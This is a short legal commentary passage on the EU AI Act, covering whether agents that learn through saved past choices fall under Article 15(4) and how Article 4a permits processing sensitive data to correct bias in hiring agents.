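Article 15(4) doesn't say whether an agent continues to learn if its model's weights never change but it saves its past choices and reads them later. Many agents work this way, and it can create a feedback loop just as well as changing the weights. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15 before the postponement.

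A related provision, the new Article 4a, already applies and lets firms process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. For deployers of high-risk systems, and for other AI systems, it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Firms must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. An employer can therefore already check a hiring agent for this kind of loop, although Article 4a doesn't require it to.
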